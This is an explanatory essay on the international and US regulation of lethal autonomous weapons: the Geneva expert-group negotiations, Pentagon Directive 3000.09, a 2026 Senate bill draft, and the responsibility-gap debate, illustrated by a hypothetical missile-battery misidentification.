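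Governments disagree about when a change to a weapon requires another review. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2017. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, called for reviews of modifications with "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. By September 2026 negotiators were arguing over the word "substantial", which worried Mexico and Belgium, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript. The negotiators ran out of time, and a week later France and the United States both named the review of modified systems as unfinished business, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of preparations for the November conference. Even a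 strict rule on modifications would not cover the airliner case unless connecting a new radar counts as a modification.

### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target or to be able to steer the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. A commander could exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and why to release a system that then finds its own targets.

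This flexibility suits linked systems, because a navy can treat the tracker differently from the launcher. But the directive sets no minimum for human attention. Two officials could cite the same wording even if one thinks ten seconds of attention is appropriate for a building target and the other thinks it takes half an hour.

The Pentagon must test weapons under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Operators must have training and a display they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in an urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or very large attacks do not need this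 approval, so automatic missile defence is largely exempt.

These requirements come from the 2023 edition of the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has completed the revision due in early September 2026. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put parts of the directive into law. It would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement and keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft is more specific than the directive about what these phrases mean. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control if it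 failed. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records would be especially useful for linked systems, because investigators could see which program introduced an error. Reports of near misses could expose a fault like the Patriot's before anyone died. The draft still supports autonomy, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its only categorical ban is on delegating decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

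The draft would also make the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, responsible for checking that systems work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. In July the provisions were still a committee draft. To become law, they had to pass both chambers of Congress in the same form and be signed by the president, and it is unclear whether they did.

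### What governments agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. After three years of drafting, the expert group adopted a non-binding report with "elements" for a future instrument. The report is dated Friday 4 September, although delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday.

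Its definition, in paragraph 25, covers weapons and other technology "operating together" if the combination can identify, choose and attack a target, and cause deaths, without a human operator's intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari compares this with earlier drafts, which referred to an integrated combination. A missile battery that receives data from a weather station can fire without it, so the two would not have counted as functionally integrated, but they could still be "operating together". The chair told delegates that the new wording meant much the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

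Sari also points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the program that confirms it may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can list the parts of the weapon in advance. Read literally, the definition could include any asset that can feed such a network, and states might have to review all of them under Article 36. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw. Reviewing the frigate's tracker or classifier seems right, since either can cause a wrongful attack, but reviewing every weather station would waste the reviewers' time.

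Before adoption, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the paragraph in a transcribed United Nations session. On that understanding, whether a system counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. Much as in the American directive, a system still counts as autonomous if people give it only a category of target, but not if they select a particular group of targets themselves.

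Decision-support software mostly falls outside the definition. A program that nominates buildings for officers to approve does not meet it by itself, because the program cannot engage a target. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* makes a similar distinction, describing software that points out objects to a human operator but cannot respond to them. If the same program sends its list to a weapon that can fire without approval, the combination is covered. On the chair's reading, this should be true even when an officer approves every shot, because the combined system can still fire without approval.

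The definition does not specify how much a person must do to count as intervening. An officer who approved a name after 20 seconds, as Israeli officers described doing in Gaza, would probably qualify. Rules based on this definition would then not cover the practice that has most worried critics of decision-support software, though the ordinary law of armed conflict would still apply.

### What negotiators removed

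The adopted report affirms that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law, and includes measures on risk and accountability. But according to Human Rights Watch, the final text dropped its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, as well as the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening widely supported provisions.

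Those four words did not appear consistently across drafts. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that every earlier version had referred to predictability, reliability and traceability. But the December 2025 draft does not, and on 2 September Mexico welcomed the *introduction* of predictability, explainability and traceability. Drafters seem to have restored the words during 2026, and negotiators removed them again in the last days.

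A reasonable argument against requiring explainability is that it might rule out a learned classifier that makes fewer mistakes than one whose rules people can read. Traceability is harder to argue against, because logging which program changed a label, and when, takes almost no time in combat. States may fear that logs would expose secrets, and Turkey insisted that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data, but a state could keep a log for its own investigators without publishing it.

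Brazil also objected that the final version did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. The December draft had stated this as a separate ban. France said the group still had work to do on other subjects, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. Those limits matter for agents and for groups of drones that replan after losing contact. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

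### Two more years of talks

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations asked the November review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some systems and regulate others. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, about 55% of its members. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution that, according to the Red Cross, called for negotiating an instrument.

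Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules but could not get consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings that week. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

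The decision, made on 21 November, gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

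The United States opposes binding rules and prefers national guidelines. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that it also sought flexibility in the September text on how people exercise judgement. Its delegation still praised that text for clarifying the role of human judgement. It asked for more time, smaller groups of legal and technical specialists, and a voluntary exchange of national practice, arguing that the technology is changing quickly and that nobody has yet worked out in detail how existing rules apply.

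Russia sees no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argues that these weapons could reduce civilian harm. That may be true for some of them, but showing it would require evidence about a particular weapon in a particular setting.

Turkey joined the September consensus but denied that the report creates any new obligation. Its delegation understood "must" to refer only to duties a state already has, and did not want the wording treated as settled customary law. It rejected any reading that would require constant direct human control, and did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument. The report would not change any government's behaviour if they all read it this way.

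Supporters of a treaty answer that governments can interpret the same general rules differently. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches", and New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would give states common obligations. Some governments take positions in between. Switzerland is open to combining binding and non-binding parts. Singapore doubts that a treaty would achieve much without the states best able to build these weapons, and India wants more time and doesn't want the technology stigmatized.

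The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the November decision a missed opportunity. The ICRC (2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to limit the rest to military objectives "by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a house becomes one only through soldiers' use of it. This rule would suit classifiers, which can recognize a tank by its shape but cannot tell from a house's shape who is inside.

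The treaty banning anti-personnel mines offers some evidence for both sides. Its supporters gave up on consensus and signed it in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. Most states joined, and many destroyed their stocks. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, five European states that border Russia withdrew. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the convention could similarly set a standard for many armies, but it would not restrain the states most likely to use such weapons in large numbers.

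### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. We hold the maker of an ordinary machine responsible for defects and its operator responsible for misuse, because each can know how it will behave. But a machine that keeps learning changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough to deserve the blame.

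Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) extends the worry to war. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, and rejects each. The programmers may have warned about the weapon's limits, and blaming them for its later choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

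Both arguments depend on a lack of control, but few military classifiers keep learning in service. A commander can know that a fixed classifier mislabels about 5% of boats without knowing which ones it will get wrong. Similarly, an artillery officer cannot know exactly where each shell will land, but can still be reckless to fire near a school. People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot foresee the particular accident. This reply works less well for an AI agent that chooses its own steps, because it may have no reliable error rate.

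Suppose a coastal missile battery uses two companies' products. Company A's classifier labels a wooden passenger boat as an enemy attack craft, with a score of 55%. Company B's program has no field for the score, so its screen shows only "hostile, priority 1". A lieutenant has ten seconds to decide whether to approve a missile launch. She approves it, and 12 passengers die. Company A's manual had warned that the classifier often confuses small wooden boats with attack craft.

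On Sparrow's view, this looks like a responsibility gap. Company A gave a warning, Company B passed on only a label, and the lieutenant had no time to check. She deserves little blame if nobody told her about wooden boats. A criminal court would probably agree, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness.

The commander is harder to excuse. Suppose the boat was 10 km away and moving at 40 knots, or about 20.6 metres per second, and a real attack craft would have to come within 4 km to fire. It would have needed

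6,000 m ÷ 20.6 m/s ≈ 290 seconds

to get that close. Even if the battery's own missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, the lieutenant could have had about four minutes to point a camera at the boat. The enemy did not impose the ten-second limit. Someone on her own side chose it, and if this was the commander, he or she controlled the very thing that made the check impossible. The duty to verify targets also falls on those who planned how the battery would work.

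The integrator, who connected the two products, deserves much of the blame if they had read the manual and still dropped the score, although Müller and colleagues find that people tend to overlook integrators after a failure. Company B shares the blame if it knew that its program would discard such warnings, and Company A would deserve more if it had hidden the weakness. Blame for a shared failure need not fall on one person, but there is a danger that each party will blame another. A military can reduce this danger by naming a person, before the battery enters service, who must approve each connection between products.

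Even if the screen showed the score, the lieutenant had four minutes and the testers had been thorough, an unusual boat could still fool both the classifier and the officer who looks at the video. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame. Matthias would be right that no individual is responsible, but the same can happen when an officer uses binoculars. Sparrow's requirement that someone answer for every death would rule out many ordinary weapons along with autonomous ones.

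A state can still be responsible when no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they break the rules. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier, but this does not help victims' families if a mistake was reasonable and therefore lawful, or if no court will hear them.

The families of those killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, largely because they arose from combat. Four years later the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. No court examined what the Aegis display had shown the crew or whether its makers should have designed it differently.

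The expert group's December 2025 draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Under that principle, the battery's software cannot be held responsible, but the principle does not identify which person should be. To find out, investigators would need to know whether Company A's classifier sent the score of 55% and where the score was lost. They could learn this only from a log of what passed between the two programs.
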